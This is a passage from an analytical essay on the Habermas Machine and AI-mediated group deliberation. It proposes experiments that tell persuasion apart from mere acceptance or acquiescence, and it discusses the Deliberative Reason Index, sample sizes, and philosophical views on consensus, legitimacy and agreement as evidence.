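Another test is to have participants write a new paragraph about prisons in their own words, without seeing the group statement. Coders then rate each paragraph's position from 1 to 7 and list its reasons. They don't know who wrote it, which kind of session the writer attended, or whether it was written before or after the session. A second paragraph would have added only about five minutes to each of DeepMind's discussions.

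Joan's second paragraph should take a different position from her first and give a reason for it. Ruth's two paragraphs should take the same position, though she may express it better in the second. Martin and Leila should write roughly what they wrote before, while Owen may write two vague sentences.

People can repeat phrases from a group statement without having thought about them, which is a reason to wait a few weeks before asking them to write a paragraph giving their own view. Some online participants will have a chatbot write it. Coders may also mistake fluency for conviction, so they should score each participant's position separately from the quality of the argument.

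Judgments on concrete cases require less writing. Participants read about, say, the woman caught shoplifting for the sixth time, a man who burgled an empty house, and a carer who stole from a client. For each case, they choose between prison and a community sentence. Dong and colleagues used a similar method to measure ambiguity, but they asked what a text permits, whereas here participants say what they themselves want. Researchers can give each person one set of cases before the session and a different set afterwards, assigning the sets at random so that the cases are equally harsh on average at both times.

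If Joan has changed her mind, she should send fewer of these people to prison than before. The others should decide about as they did at the start. The wording must make clear that each person should give their own judgment, because Martin has accepted the statement for the group's purposes and might otherwise apply it out of loyalty.

Someone can fail this test and still believe the general claim because, as Cohen pointed out, people may not believe what follows from their beliefs. Joan may sincerely want fewer people in prison and still find a reason to jail each offender she reads about. That would show her agreement with Ruth is limited, but not that she was pretending.

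### Changing the text

Researchers can also keep the rating question and change the text. They might show participants a version that makes the same proposals in plainer language, a reversed version that calls for more use of prison, or a statement the machine wrote for another group. Each participant should see only one of these, since people who see several may try to look consistent.

The reversed version mainly tests for acquiescence. Owen will probably agree with it, as he agrees with most things, while Joan and Ruth should reject it. Leila should prefer it to the original because she wants longer sentences. If 80% of participants endorse the original and 30% endorse the reversal, some of the 30% must be like Leila, so researchers need the initial position ratings to estimate how many are like Owen.

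A good reversal of the prison paragraph would flip only the main recommendation, because reversing every part would produce nonsense. It would keep the reassuring tone so that it sounds as reasonable as the original.

Another group's statement is more useful for detecting ratification. Leila endorsed the paragraph because of how her own group produced it, and that reason doesn't apply to a text from five strangers, even if it makes the same proposals. Joan and Ruth should endorse both statements, though Ruth may like the other group's less if it expresses her view less well. Martin is harder to predict, because he might let any moderate paragraph stand.

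A lower rating for another group's statement doesn't prove ratification, because that statement may say something different or be badly written. Researchers would need to make sure the two statements take the same position and have outsiders rate their quality. The reworded version may also differ in meaning, which independent readers could check by applying both versions to the same cases.

### Asking about belief and acceptance separately

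The easiest test is to replace the single endorsement item with two: "I believe this statement is right" and "I can live with this as the group's position". Martin and Leila should agree only with the second, while Joan and Ruth should agree with both.

Even with only the totals, if 80% of participants can live with a statement and 50% believe it, we know that at least 30% accept it without believing it. A third question, about whether the process was fair, could help distinguish Leila from Martin.

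Owen will probably agree with both items, so this test alone would not distinguish him from Joan and Ruth. Participants who see both items on one screen may also assume that they call for different answers, and so draw a distinction they hadn't made before. To check for this, researchers could give each item to a different random half of the sample and see whether the gap remains.

### Money and counterarguments

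Participants could receive a £5 bonus and choose whether to keep it, give it to a charity that campaigns for fewer people in prison, or give it to one that campaigns for tougher sentences. Offering both charities helps separate people's views on prison from their generosity. The session should make Joan more likely to choose the first charity. Ruth would probably choose it anyway. Leila should choose the second if she gives at all, and Owen will probably keep the money.

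A donation is harder to dismiss as politeness than a tick in a box, but whether any one person donates is weak evidence of what they believe. Joan may need the £5, or dislike the charity for reasons unrelated to prisons. Researchers should therefore compare how much whole groups of participants give, and not assume that everyone who keeps the money is unconvinced.

In the last test, participants read a strong argument against the statement, preferably one made by someone who believes it, and then rate their position again. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the attitude changes in the Florida experiment resisted counterarguments. In the prison group, Owen may well agree with whichever text he read last. Joan should keep at least part of her new view, because she has a reason for it, and Ruth should hardly move. Martin and Leila did not change their views, so their position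 ratings should stay the same as at the start.

But someone who believes a view may reasonably change their mind on hearing a good argument against it, and someone who resists the argument may just be stubborn. It is fairer to compare Joan with people like Ruth, who held the same view before the session. If Joan's rating falls by half a point and theirs do too, her belief is about as firm as theirs. This test has to come last because it may change the views that the other tests measure.

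### What each reading predicts

| Test | Belief change (Joan) | Acceptance (Martin and Leila) | Acquiescence (Owen) | Articulation (Ruth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently unrelated survey weeks later | Keeps the new view | Gives the original view | Unpredictable | Gives the original view, which already fitted |
| Paragraph in own words | New position, with reasons | Original position | Vague or very short | Original position, perhaps better put |
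| Concrete cases | Judgments shift towards the statement | No shift | No clear pattern | No shift, because they already fitted |
| Reworded version | Agrees | Martin probably accepts it, Leila may not | Agrees | Agrees, perhaps less warmly |
| Reversed version | Rejects it | Depends on original view | Agrees | Rejects it |
| Another group's statement | Agrees if it says the same | Martin may accept it, Leila has less reason to | Agrees | Agrees if it puts the view well |
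| "I believe this" and "I can live with this" | Yes to both | Yes only to the second | Yes to both | Yes to both |
| Donation | More support for reform than without the session | No change | Keeps the money or chooses arbitrarily | Supports reform with or without the session |
| Strong counterargument | Keeps part of the new view | No new view to lose | Follows the latest text | Hardly moves |

Joan and Ruth give the same final answers on most of these tests because both now hold the view. Only a measurement from before the session can show that Joan's view is new. A researcher who ran the tests only after the session could estimate how many people believed the statement but not how many it had persuaded.

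Combining two tests can make it a good deal easier to identify people who were persuaded. In the earlier example of 100 people whose ratings had moved, 40 still gave their new answer after a month, and 30 of those 40 had been persuaded. Suppose that 70% of the persuaded also decide the concrete cases in line with their new answer, and that 30% of the others do so by chance. Then 21 persuaded people and 3 others pass both tests, so the share of persuaded people rises from three-quarters to seven-eighths. The gain would be smaller if unpersuaded people who passed the first test also tended to pass the second, as they might if they had made up reasons to justify a remembered rating.

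### Do people share their reasons?

Passing all seven tests wouldn't show that Joan and Ruth agree for the same reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) offers the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) as a way to measure this for a whole group.

Participants first place 20 to 40 statements about the issue, covering both facts and values, on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". They then rank a short list of policies, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate one correlation between their responses to the statements and another between their policy rankings. Both run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. A pair is consistent if the two correlations match, meaning that the two people agree about the policies as much as they agree about the statements.

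Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a compact formula:

> DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, across all pairs)

A perfectly consistent group scores 1. Here are some invented correlations for three members of the prison group after their session, when Joan and Ruth want fewer prisoners and Leila doesn't:

| Pair | Reasons | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
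| Joan and Ruth | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Joan and Leila | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ruth and Leila | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The average gap is about 0.37, so the DRI is 0.27. Ruth and Leila are the most consistent pair, although they disagree. Joan and Ruth rank the policies identically but are the least consistent, because their reasons are only partly alike.

Now suppose Leila gives way and copies the others' policy ranking, but her reasons stay the same. All three policy correlations become 1.0, the gaps grow to 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2, and the DRI falls sharply to −0.67, even though the group is now unanimous on policy. This is how the index detects agreement on an outcome without matching reasons.

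If Leila had been persuaded, her reasons would have changed too. If they then correlated at 0.8 with Joan's and 0.7 with Ruth's, the gaps would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, and the DRI would be 0.27, the same as when she disagreed. So a steady score doesn't mean that nobody changed their mind. Niemeyer and colleagues say that DRI is "not a measure of consensus". It doesn't measure persuasion either, so it needs to be read alongside the position ratings.

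### What the index found in real forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums, most of them made up of randomly selected citizens. The DRI rose in 16 and fell in three, and they estimate that taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. The largest rise came in a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who discussed what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. At the start, the jurors agreed on many of the considerations but not on the policies, and their DRI was −0.07. By the end it was 0.49.

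Two of the studies included control groups that answered the survey twice without deliberating. In one, from Uppsala in Sweden, Niemeyer and colleagues report that the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the scores of two deliberating groups rose from 0.34 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.67. In the other, an Australian study on genome editing, the control group's score went from 0.43 to 0.45 and the deliberating group's from 0.34 to 0.47. These comparisons make it less likely that the gains came from answering the same questions twice, but most of the forums had no control group, and the main analysis included only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated.

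Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the score, since people who merely go along with the group will change their policies but not their reasons, as Leila did in the example. But if people conformed on both, the score could rise. The researchers reply that participants answered in private and that pairs who still disagreed about reasons and policies also became more consistent. This is a reasonable answer to worries about group pressure, but it is less convincing against self-justification. Leila might give way on policy first and find reasons to match later, as some participants in the choice-blindness experiments did, and the index would count this as improved reasoning.

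Scores from different surveys aren't directly comparable, because a score of 0.4 could be respectable in one and no better than guessing in another. By the formula above, people who answered 30 statements at random would score roughly 0.1 on average if they ranked five policies, and roughly 0.4 if they ranked ten. Short rankings match or clash by luck more often, which widens the gaps.

Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, also found high scores for random answers, averaging 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. The simulation split each group in half and compared how statements and policies were related in the two halves, instead of comparing pairs of people, so those figures don't apply directly to scores based on pairs. Veri proposes a correction that reduces the influence of correlations near zero. It lowered the scores of random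 answers in the simulations, but the printed formula would raise them, so researchers should check the code before using the correction. A simpler precaution is to shuffle the real answers many times and see what scores chance alone produces. CRAN's *deliberr* (2025), a free software package, calculates the index and supports permutation tests, which work this way.

Compiling the statements takes the most work. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, explains that researchers usually draw them from long interviews and large media analyses, with no standard procedure. DeepMind's participants never rated such a list, so nobody can calculate the index from the published Habermas Machine data. A prison study would need its own list, covering deterrence, desert, cost, public safety and any other considerations people raise.

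### Scoring rules can double the rate of consensus

Whether a group is unanimous depends on whose answers are counted. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 human groups who had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, by text chat. In this task, people see four cards and decide which ones they need to turn over to check a rule. A group reached full consensus if its members ended with identical selections.

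| Whose answers count | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| Every member's selection, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Selections of members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |

About a fifth of the participants never posted anything. Under the first rule, the software kept their last selection, so one silent member with an old answer could break a consensus. Under the last rule, that member didn't count. The consensus rate more than doubled from the first row to the last, even though nobody had changed their mind.

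Researchers would face similar choices about prisons. If four people agree with the claim and Owen is neutral, they could call the group unanimous because nobody disagrees, or divided because not everyone agrees. People who don't return for a later survey are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 people changed position during the session, 70 of them answer a month later, and 28 of those 70 have kept their new position. The share who kept it is 40% among those who answered. If the researchers carry forward the last known rating of the 30 missing people, those 30 count as having kept their new position, and the share rises to 58%. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the data and report the results under the alternatives.

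Using AI agents as participants would avoid missing answers, but the agents would be a poor guide to how often real groups agree. Shao gave each agent one participant's initial answer and let the agents discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human had posted, the agents reached full consensus 85% or 96% of the time, depending on the model's mode, compared with 51% for the humans. In a small additional test on the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents converged less than people had. It therefore isn't clear whether simulated participants would overstate or understate agreement.

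### An experiment on the prison question

Several of these tests could go into one experiment about the claim that "we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison". Researchers would randomly assign people to groups of five and the groups to four arms:

| Arm | Learns what its own members think | Reads an AI-written statement | Helps to shape that statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
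| Another group's statement | No | Yes | No |
| Opinions only | Yes | No | No |
| No discussion | No | No | No |

Everyone first rates their position and writes a short opinion. Li and colleagues asked only for positions at this stage, because more questions might have prompted the reflection they wanted to study. The prison experiment needs the written opinions to detect articulation, but participants in all four arms write them, so any effect of writing should be the same in each arm.

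The first arm then goes through the usual Habermas Machine procedure. Each group in the second arm reads and critiques the texts of a first-arm group that started with a similar split, and the researchers tell its members where the texts came from. Groups in the third arm read and rate their own members' opinions. Participants in the fourth arm spend the time on an unrelated task and are assigned to groups only for the analysis.

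At the end of the session, people in the first two arms answer the separate questions about whether they believe the statement and whether they can live with it. They also rate either a reworded or a reversed version of the statement. Only half of the groups in each arm rate their position a second time, so the researchers can later see whether giving that rating makes people stick to it.

Four weeks later, everyone receives the apparently unrelated survey. The claim about prisons comes early, among questions on other subjects. The concrete cases, the new paragraph, the donation and the counterargument follow in that order, since by then it no longer matters if people guess the survey's purpose.

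The main outcome is the position rating after four weeks. Averaging the ratings makes sense because agreement with this claim rose overall in DeepMind's citizens' assembly, but movements in opposite directions would cancel out. The researchers should also measure how far each person's later rating is from the average initial rating of the other four members, and compare this distance across the arms. The groups that exist only on paper show how much the distance would shrink without any contact.

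### How many people it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two arms. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.75 points, this is 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, or what they would see if 35 people in 100 moved up by one point. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number needed in each arm is

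> *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

This assumes that people's answers are independent, but members of a group influence one another. The *intraclass correlation* measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in general. If it is 0.05 and the groups have five members, the researchers must multiply the number of people per arm by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2, which gives about 470. That means 95 groups in each arm and 1,900 people in total, slightly more than DeepMind's three main cohorts combined.

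A value of 0.05 may be too optimistic, because a procedure that brings groups together makes their members more alike. At 0.2, each arm would need about 700 people, though accounting for initial ratings could roughly halve that number if they correlate at about 0.7 with the later ones. The researchers would also have to recruit extra people. Li and colleagues started with 1,465 and ended with 1,173 after a single session of about half an hour, and a survey four weeks later would lose more.

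### What would count for each reading

There would be strong evidence of belief change if, after four weeks, people in the first arm supported having fewer prisoners more strongly than people in the no-discussion arm, sent fewer of the imaginary offenders to prison, and gave new reasons in their own words. The other two arms would help to explain the change. If another group's statement changed people's views just as much, the arguments in the text were probably responsible. If only the group's own statement did, taking part must have mattered, perhaps because the text answered people's own objections or because they felt attached to the group. If reading opinions had the same effect, the AI-written statement was unnecessary.

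If people accepted the statement without coming to believe it, many more would say that they could live with it than that they believed it, and those who only accepted it would later answer like people in the no-discussion arm. This would be ratification only if people also accepted their own group's statement much more readily than another group's statement with the same proposals, especially if they thought their own group's process had been fair.

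If the reversed version got nearly as much agreement as the original, including from people whose initial ratings contradicted it, acquiescence would be the most likely explanation. If the statement had only articulated views people already held, most would say they believed it, and blind coders would find the same position in the paragraphs they wrote at the start of the session. Their later ratings and judgments would also match those of similar people who had no discussion.

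The results would probably be mixed, and finding no difference between the arms after four weeks wouldn't prove that nobody was persuaded. With about 470 people per arm and the same assumptions, the margin of error would be ±0.14 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point. Even if the estimate were zero, one person in eight could still have moved up by two points.

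## Does it matter whether people believe the statement or only accept it?

A residents' association can write to the council about street lighting without an experiment with 1,900 people. It needs a letter that its members will stand by, and people like Martin will do that for many statements they don't quite believe.

The importance of the difference between belief and acceptance depends on how people use the statement. If they only need to act together, acceptance is usually enough. It can also be enough if someone presents the statement as the view of a public, as long as nobody calls it belief. But if someone cites the agreement as evidence that the statement is right, acceptance provides none, and even sincere endorsement may provide very little, because a machine selected the text for its appeal.

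### Agreeing on what to do

Tessler and colleagues (2026) begin with the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the system went by how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably give them. Critics thought this was unfair to the elderly and took too little account of medical urgency. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm that weighs ten variables won wide praise from doctors and patient groups. It is hard to imagine that everyone involved came to agree on what a fair allocation is, but hospitals only needed a rule that people with different views would follow.

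Tessler and colleagues mean something similar by "common ground", an idea they take from the philosopher of language Robert Stalnaker. If Ruth says "let's suppose that prison does deter burglars", she and Leila can talk on that basis without Ruth conceding anything outside the conversation. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as a precursor to negotiation or a decision. For that purpose, a group only has to know which points its members are willing not to dispute for now.

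John Beatty and Alfred Moore defended a comparable standard for groups of experts in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). In what they call "deliberative acceptance", the members of a group discuss a claim and then let it stand as the group's view, even if some still have private doubts. *Political Authority and Scientific Authority* (Moore and Beatty 2012) applies the idea to the public's trust in scientists. Health officials who call a vaccine safe mainly want parents to have their children vaccinated, and a parent with doubts can do that. This counts against a distinction theorists often draw, in which governments issue commands for people to obey and scientists issue statements for people to believe.

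Moore and Beatty see two advantages in asking only for acceptance. People can keep questioning a claim they have accepted, and it is fair to hold them responsible for accepting it. If Martin has agreed to let the prison paragraph stand, the others can reasonably complain if he campaigns against it the next day, but not if he remains unconvinced by it.

Acceptance is less useful when a group faces a decision that its text doesn't cover. Suppose the government offers the area money for either a new prison wing or more probation officers. Joan can work out what she thinks from her reasons for wanting fewer prisoners. Martin has only the paragraph, and if it doesn't mention probation officers, he will probably rely on his own view. Shared beliefs are therefore more useful to a group that has to make many decisions together than to a group that has to send one letter.

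### When nobody believes what "we believe"

Tessler and colleagues mention that the machine's statements in the 2024 experiments expressed shared values in phrases like "We believe ABC". If Martin and Leila only accept such a statement, "we believe" seems to describe them wrongly.

On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory, it might not matter whether people believe the statement or only accept it. As Andersen (2017) explains, Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it. They can form this commitment even if most or all of them personally believe something else. They only have to express their willingness to let the claim stand as the group's belief. For example, five union representatives might settle on a pay claim of 4% when two of them think 3% would be right and three think 6%. On Gilbert's account, they can truthfully write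 "we believe that 4% is fair", even though none of them personally believes it.

A joint commitment helps a group act because it binds the members. If one of the five tells a newspaper that 4% is absurd, the others are entitled to rebuke that person, which they wouldn't be if everyone had only stated a personal opinion. But Gilbert thought a collective belief could also discourage scientists from pursuing their doubts and incline them to ignore evidence against the group's view. So acceptance may not leave people's private judgment as free as Moore and Beatty hope. Much probably depends on whether the group openly records that some members have doubts.

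The DeepMind groups probably didn't form any joint commitment, because participants only gave their personal ratings in private and never told one another that they would stand by the text. A council or union that used the machine for real decisions would also need its members to adopt the text openly, which would bring back some of the social pressure that private mediation removes.

### How long acceptance lasts

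A group often has to keep acting together for years, and people who merely accept an arrangement may abandon it when they no longer need it. Rawls made this point in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*. A modus vivendi is like a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would be against its interests, and would break it if the balance of power changed. Rawls gives the example of religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so they would have tolerated each other only as long as neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rules for its own moral reasons and would go on supporting them if it became dominant.

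This objection to relying on acceptance is serious, but it applies more to some people who accept a text than to others. Suppose a new government wants longer prison sentences, so Leila's side could now get everything it wants. She would drop the prison paragraph if she had accepted it only because her side was weak, but she accepted it because everyone had a fair say, and that is still true after the election. Martin is more likely to stop supporting the text once the group has handed it in, though perhaps more from indifference than calculation.

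Rawls also thought that acceptance could grow into belief, as when people put up with a constitution reluctantly at first and come to value it after seeing it work for a generation. Belief doesn't always last, either. If Joan's new view fades as quickly as the average change did in the UK persuasion experiments, Leila's promise to respect the outcome could easily outlast it.

### Speaking for other people

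Organisers also use agreement to tell officials what a community wants. Karpowitz and Mansbridge, in *Disagreement and Consensus*, describe a group in Princeton, New Jersey, that favoured a deliberative approach to town planning. Its leaders said at least twice that "there is community consensus". A council hearing this could conclude that it can go ahead without much opposition, even from residents who have never discussed the plan.

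Leila endorsed the prison paragraph because she got a fair hearing, but her neighbour had no say in it, so Leila's fair hearing gives the neighbour no reason to accept it. Joan's reason was that short sentences make people lose their jobs and homes. If that is true, it is as relevant to the neighbour as it is to Joan. The neighbour might still accept the result because the members were chosen by lottery and anyone could have been picked. But that is a reason to trust citizens' assemblies generally, and it doesn't depend on how the members rated this paragraph.

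Acceptance can still give a decision legitimacy, provided that the organisers report it as acceptance. A council can reasonably base a decision on the result "Of 200 members, 150 would let this stand as our recommendation, and 90 of them think it is right." Reporting this as "75% agree" would hide that 60 of the 150 accepted the statement without being convinced.

Alfred Moore and Kieran O'Doherty (2014) proposed *deliberative voting*, which preserves more of this information. Serota and O'Doherty (2022), in *The Discursive Functions of Deliberative Voting*, studied its use in Halifax, Canada, where 24 residents spent a weekend in 2016 discussing which cancer drugs the public should pay for. The residents produced 16 recommendations and voted on each by pressing a button for yes, no or abstain. After each vote, the facilitator asked those who hadn't voted yes to explain why. The organisers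 sent the reasons to policymakers along with the votes.

Moore and O'Doherty distinguish three kinds of disagreement that can come out in this way:

| Kind | What it means | Example from Halifax |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | A conflict of values that discussion hasn't resolved | Sam opposed a rule requiring full disclosure of trial data because it might keep promising drugs off the market. |
| Nuanced | An objection to the wording or scope | Hua voted against giving priority to drugs that improve access "where access is poor", because she wanted better access for every patient. |
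| Marginal | A reservation that isn't real opposition and doesn't fit easily into the text | Wyatt abstained on dropping a drug when an equally good one costs less, because he assumed that the government already did this. |

From the tally alone, Hua would have looked like an opponent of better access, when she wanted more of it than the recommendation offered. The group was also more likely to revise its text in response to nuanced disagreements than actual ones. However, most of the explanations expressed actual disagreement, which the group could record but rarely resolve.

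Deliberative voting distinguishes between kinds of dissent better than between kinds of consent. The record included people's reasons for refusing to vote yes, but it would have listed both a convinced supporter and someone like Martin simply as a yes. Organisers could fix this by splitting the yes vote into belief and acceptance, like the two rating items suggested earlier. They should probably collect these votes privately, since the facilitator in Halifax questioned dissenters in front of the whole group, and some people will vote yes to avoid that.

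### Should a machine aim at agreement at all?

Several critics of the Habermas Machine object to the decision to build a system that looks for agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design treats agreement as the necessary outcome of a discussion, so a group that finds its differences irreconcilable counts as a failure. For Habermas, people who argue with one another have to be open to agreement, but they may well not reach it. In a late article, he even called consensus "unattainable". According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe raises a similar objection and adds that people lose some autonomy if they cannot contest how a system represents them.

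Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), bases the objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values conflict permanently. Justice can require punishment where mercy requires leniency, and more discussion won't remove the conflict. Wichers thinks democracy's achievement is that people who lose a vote can keep arguing and later reverse the decision. On this view, anyone who builds a machine to optimise for agreement has decided, before any discussion, that agreement is the purpose of politics.

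The developers reasonably reply that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject, and that the machine shouldn't produce binding policy on its own. They also count a clearly stated disagreement as common ground. Participants in the experiments did reject statements, and the critique phase partly addresses Volpe's worry.

The critics are still right that some statement always wins under this procedure. In the earlier example of an election between three prison drafts, the compromise won although four of the five members somewhat disagreed with it. Suppose the ballot had also offered "no group statement", and everyone had preferred it to any draft they disagreed with. That option would have beaten the compromise by four votes to one and won the election under the same voting rule. Adding it would take almost no extra work. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation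 with LLMs* suggests further safeguards. Each statement would include a line naming the remaining conflicts of value, participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and they would have to ratify the final text and could veto it.

Berlin's argument also supports acceptance in one respect. If Leila's demand for just deserts and Ruth's wish for leniency can't be reconciled, they can't settle prison policy by coming to believe the same thing, only by accepting an arrangement that neither thinks ideal. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) describe a way to combine such differences with agreement at a higher level, or "meta-consensus". Ruth and Leila might keep their own values while each recognises the other's as a legitimate basis for an opinion about prisons. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that the way people reach a meta-consensus needs scrutiny too. An AI could describe Leila's position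 so gently that Ruth readily calls it legitimate.

Wichers distinguishes tools that feed into democratic conflict from tools that replace it. Her example of a tool that feeds into conflict is a chatbot that a new Japanese party, Team Mirai, used before a 2026 election. It answered more than 38,000 questions about the party's proposals and collected over 6,000 suggestions, and the party then had to choose which concerns to take up and defend them to voters. She classes the Habermas Machine as a tool that replaces conflict. But whether it does so depends on how people use it, and so far researchers have used it only in experiments. If a party asked the machine to draft a compromise between its factions and then fought an election on the result, there would be as much democratic conflict as before.

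### People who never meet

Another objection is that the participants never talk to one another, so they don't defend their opinions or hear anyone's answer. Palomo Hernández counts only four times that they take part, twice to write and twice to evaluate what the machine has written. He concludes that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

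In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra also criticises the 2024 study, which measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He thinks much of the value of deliberation lies in the friction between people, which can teach them why others care about something. Without measures of trust or respect, he says, we can't tell whether the machine merely found "a linguistic compromise" that left the underlying tensions unresolved.

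The participants did have some exchange, since they read a text based on other people's opinions, objected to it, and saw how their objections were handled. Their ratings of the fixed claims also changed slightly, so the process didn't simply take their preferences as given. In surveys after the sessions, participants frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Private mediation also has advantages for people who would otherwise keep quiet. An organiser could combine it with a meeting by having the group talk first and then use the machine to draft its conclusions.

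But none of this shows that the participants trusted one another, and trust matters especially for acceptance. Joan's belief that short sentences do harm gives her a reason to support fewer of them whatever the others do, but Martin has only agreed to live with a compromise, and he would be foolish to keep his side if he expected the others to break theirs. Tessler and colleagues concede that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another. A process that cuts out personal contact is therefore weakest when it relies most on people accepting a statement they don't believe.

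### A machine that seems neutral

Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a neutral machine wrote it. Participants did see the machine's statements as more impartial than the human mediators'. Palomo Hernández adds that a system can look neutral while its designers make political choices. In the experiments, the participants had no say in what they discussed. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed questions they thought might provoke extremist or offensive comments.

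The choice of questions is the easiest of these problems to solve. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that this choice isn't strictly part of the machine and that participants could choose their own topics. The critique phase also makes it harder to accept a text without examining it. Tessler and colleagues foresee the opposite problem, since people often distrust algorithms, even ones that outperform humans. Researchers could measure both uncritical acceptance and distrust by showing people the same statement and telling a random half that a person wrote it.

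If the machine seemed neutral but turned out to have favoured one side's arguments throughout, that would undermine Leila's endorsement more than Joan's. Leila endorsed the paragraph because she believed the process was fair, so she would have no reason left to endorse it. Joan could check what she had learned about jobs and homes, and if it was true, she would still have her reason.

### Is agreement evidence that the statement is right?

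People also cite agreement to show that a moral claim is correct. If 200 ordinary citizens from all parts of society conclude that the country should have fewer prisoners, perhaps everyone else should take that as a sign that it's true. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, points out that philosophers could all agree on a false answer, so their agreement would count as progress only if it were a reliable sign of truth. Agreement among citizens likewise supports a moral claim only if it is a reliable sign of truth, at least for anyone who thinks moral claims can be right or wrong.

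An endorsement is evidence to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the statement is right than when it is wrong. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

> odds after the endorsement = odds before × P(endorse if right) / P(endorse if wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth would endorse a right statement with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. If a statement is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, her endorsement doubles the odds that it is right, raising the probability from 50% to 67%.

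Now suppose a machine has selected the text for approval, and has done it so well that she would endorse it with probability 0.95 if it were right and 0.90 if it were wrong. Her endorsement then raises the probability only to 51%. The table shows what happens with five people like her who judge independently:

| Result | Ordinary text | Text selected for approval |
|---|---|---|
| One person endorses it | 67% | 51% |
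| All five endorse it | 97% | 57% |
| Four endorse it and one refuses | 84% | 38% |

With these numbers, unanimous endorsement of the selected text is weaker evidence than one endorsement of the ordinary text. In the last row, where four people endorse the selected text and one refuses, the text is less likely to be right than it was at the start. Nearly everybody endorses such a text whether it is right or wrong, so the four endorsements are weak evidence. A refusal is rare in both cases, but it is twice as likely if the text is wrong.

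Acceptance weakens the evidence even without any selection. Leila would endorse any paragraph that came out of a fair process, right or wrong, so her endorsement doesn't change the probability that the paragraph is right. If half of a group were like her and half like Ruth with an ordinary text, an endorsement from a random member would raise that probability only from 50% to 56%.

Selecting for approval may favour statements that are right, if people have any moral judgment at all. Suppose half of all drafts are right, and the machine can predict perfectly which of them Ruth would endorse. If it shows her only those, two-thirds of what she sees will be right. The selection has helped, but her endorsement adds no further evidence, because she endorses everything the machine shows her. Anyone who counted both the machine's selection and her endorsement as evidence would be using the same information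 twice, and would arrive at 80% instead of 67%. The numbers for the selected text in the table describe a worse case, in which the machine has found wording that makes wrong claims almost as attractive as right ones. Nobody knows which case is closer to the real Habermas Machine.

### Judgments from before the text

Independent judgments that people made before they saw the text would restore some of the evidential weight. Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that Sunstein and the philosopher Miriam Solomon both prefer to pool such judgments, because discussion can push a group towards an extreme. DeepMind's researchers collected such judgments in the initial position ratings. The 60% of the citizens' assembly who wanted fewer prisoners at the start are therefore, in one respect, better evidence than the 75% who did at the end. By the end, members had heard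 more arguments, but they had also all read texts by the same language model, so a slant in the model could have moved many of them at once. The initial ratings don't have that problem, although members who read the same newspapers weren't entirely independent either.

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a layperson should often be more confident in a theory that a few experts reject than in one that they all accept. Unanimity suggests that the experts may not have judged independently and may have followed the majority without looking at the evidence. Several French physicists seem to have done this in the early twentieth century when they reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that doesn't exist. A few dissenters are a sign that the others could have dissented too. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a text that a machine has selected for approval, because a dissenter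 may show that nobody was forcing the group to agree, but the machine has still chosen the text that the others were likely to endorse.

Miller thinks that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus among researchers only if they mean the same things by their words, different kinds of evidence support their view, and they are socially diverse. The prison group could fail the first condition because its members may mean different things by "less serious offences". A representative assembly is socially diverse, but even very different people can agree for bad reasons. Miller gives the example of the leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and whose agreement is no evidence that they are right.

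Researchers could also have the machine write one statement in favour of having fewer prisoners and another against, making the same effort to select each for the widest possible approval. They would then show both statements to people who had contributed to neither. If 90% endorsed the first and 85% the second, the 90% would be very little evidence that people agreed on the question. If only 30% endorsed the second, good wording alone would not explain the approval of the first.

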